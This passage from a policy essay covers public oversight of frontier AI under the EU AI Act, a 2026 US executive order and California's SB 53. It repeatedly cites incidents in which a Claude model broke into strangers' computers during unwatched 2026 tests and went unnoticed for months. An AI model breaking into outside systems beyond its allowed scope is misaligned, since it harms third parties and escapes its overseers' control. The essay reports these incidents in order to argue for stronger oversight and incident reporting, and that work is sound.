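Users also don't always push companies toward safety. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many people complained that they missed the older model, some because they had grown attached to its warmth, and the company restored access for paying customers. Complaints are good evidence of how a system affects the people who complain, but they can't settle whether it is safe. OpenAI didn't have to justify its decision to a regulator in either case.

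### What the law asks of the public

The European Union's AI Act gives ordinary people several roles, but most concern particular uses of AI rather than the most capable models.

| Part of the AI Act | Who has the role | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4, AI literacy | Staff of companies that provide or use AI | Their employer must support their understanding of AI |
| Article 14, human oversight | People whom the company using the system appoints | Watching a high-risk system, overriding it or stopping it |
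| Article 85, complaints | Anyone with reason to think that someone has broken the Act | Complaining to a national supervisory authority |
| Article 86, explanation | People seriously affected by certain high-risk decisions | Asking what part the system played and the main reasons for the decision |
| Article 55, the most capable models | The developer | Testing the model, reducing its risks and reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office |

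"High-risk" covers uses such as hiring, credit and education. Article 86 helps the rejected job applicant, who can ask the employer what the software did instead of guessing. But the 2026 amendments postponed the main duties for such uses from August 2026 to December 2027. Until then, employers don't have to keep the records or appoint the overseers that a good explanation would draw on. Article 85 also gives complainants less than European privacy law does, because the authority must take a complaint into account but the Act doesn't entitle the complainant to a decision.

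Human oversight here means that a trained employee, such as a recruiter, can overrule the software. The public's role is to complain when that person fails. This arrangement makes sense for hiring, but it would not have helped with the Claude break-ins, where nobody was watching the runs as they happened. According to Anthropic, each took about 10 to 34 hours of the model's working time.

The Act relies almost entirely on institutions to oversee the most capable models. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can demand documents about such a model, test it and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that build products on a model have a specific right to complain to the AI Office about its developer, and a panel of scientists can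 send the office a formal alert, but individuals have neither right.

The Act also has a gap around internal use. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. One of its explanatory paragraphs adds that the rules should not cover models used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A lawyer could argue that breaking into a stranger's computer during a test does affect someone's rights. Still, a law that mainly takes effect when a product goes on sale is poorly suited to models that companies may never sell.

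In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary arrangement that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licence, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the government still restricted releases in practice. The Commerce Department used export controls that same month to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July, and OpenAI limited the first release of another model at the government's request.

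Government access could answer the objection that publishing evidence helps rivals, because an official bound to secrecy can read what METR had to leave out. But the public then has to judge whether the officials are doing their job. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the arrangement. Voters can't tell whether the June withdrawal averted a danger, punished a company or was a mistake, and the government's opponents have no better evidence than its supporters. Most Americans already had little confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, and secrecy gives them no reason to become more or less confident.

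California comes closest to giving the public a direct part in overseeing AI. SB 53, passed in 2025, required the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel through which developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents. It also required large developers to send the office summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. But loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury, so the break-ins during the 2026 tests, which injured nobody, would probably not have counted.

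### What the public can still insist on

Finding hidden faults in AI systems should not be left to the public. AI literacy training would not have helped a Claude user find six bad runs among 141,006, and Anthropic's own experts misread those runs at first. Teaching people to look for such faults could do harm if they took a chatbot's politeness as a sign that the developer's internal models were safe.

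People can still demand inspection without understanding how a model works. They need to know only that companies hold systems the public has not seen and are not impartial judges of them. Voters can ask whether anyone independent has examined a model, who chose the examiners, and what the company withheld from their report. They can also ask for legal protection for employees who speak out. Employees are often the only people using an unreleased model, and the sources in Mills's article are anonymous.

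Elected representatives can ask such questions on voters' behalf. On 30 September 2026, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents, and METR's president told it that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had actually observed AI systems do (Painter (2026), *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Senators can question a witness about redactions, and they could pass a law that gives an inspector the right to read the redacted material.

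People can also insist on incident reports, which can prompt other companies to look for failures of their own. OpenAI described the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, which led Anthropic to begin searching its own records two days later. By the next day, Anthropic had found three more incidents that had gone unnoticed since April. A law could require such reports instead of leaving them to a company's goodwill, and it could set a deadline, which might have brought the wiki incident to light sooner.

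The number of break-ins a company reports depends partly on how hard it looks. A company that searches hundreds of millions of records might report four, while one that never looks reports none. Voters who judged companies by these counts would punish the first and give the second a reason not to look. They should ask how hard each company looked, who checked the search, and how long it waited before telling the people affected. Anthropic notified the affected organisations within about four days of its first finds, but by then at least one break-in was more than three months old.

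The public can also demand that a named person answer for each system. Responsibility for the break-ins was easy to divide because Anthropic ordered the tests, an outside firm called Irregular built the environment, a misunderstanding between the two left the internet connected, and the model carried out the attack. Anthropic wrote that it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone. That is a decent promise, but Anthropic chose the terms. A company could also readily accept the idea, popular in the survey by Eom and colleagues, that AI systems themselves are responsible, because this would require nothing of the company.

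McCandlish is already Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, so giving one executive this job is evidently practical. A law could require every large developer to appoint such an officer, who would sign its safety statements, explain redactions to a regulator in private, and face penalties for false statements. Voters could support that rule even if they wrongly believed that chatbots look up their answers in a database.
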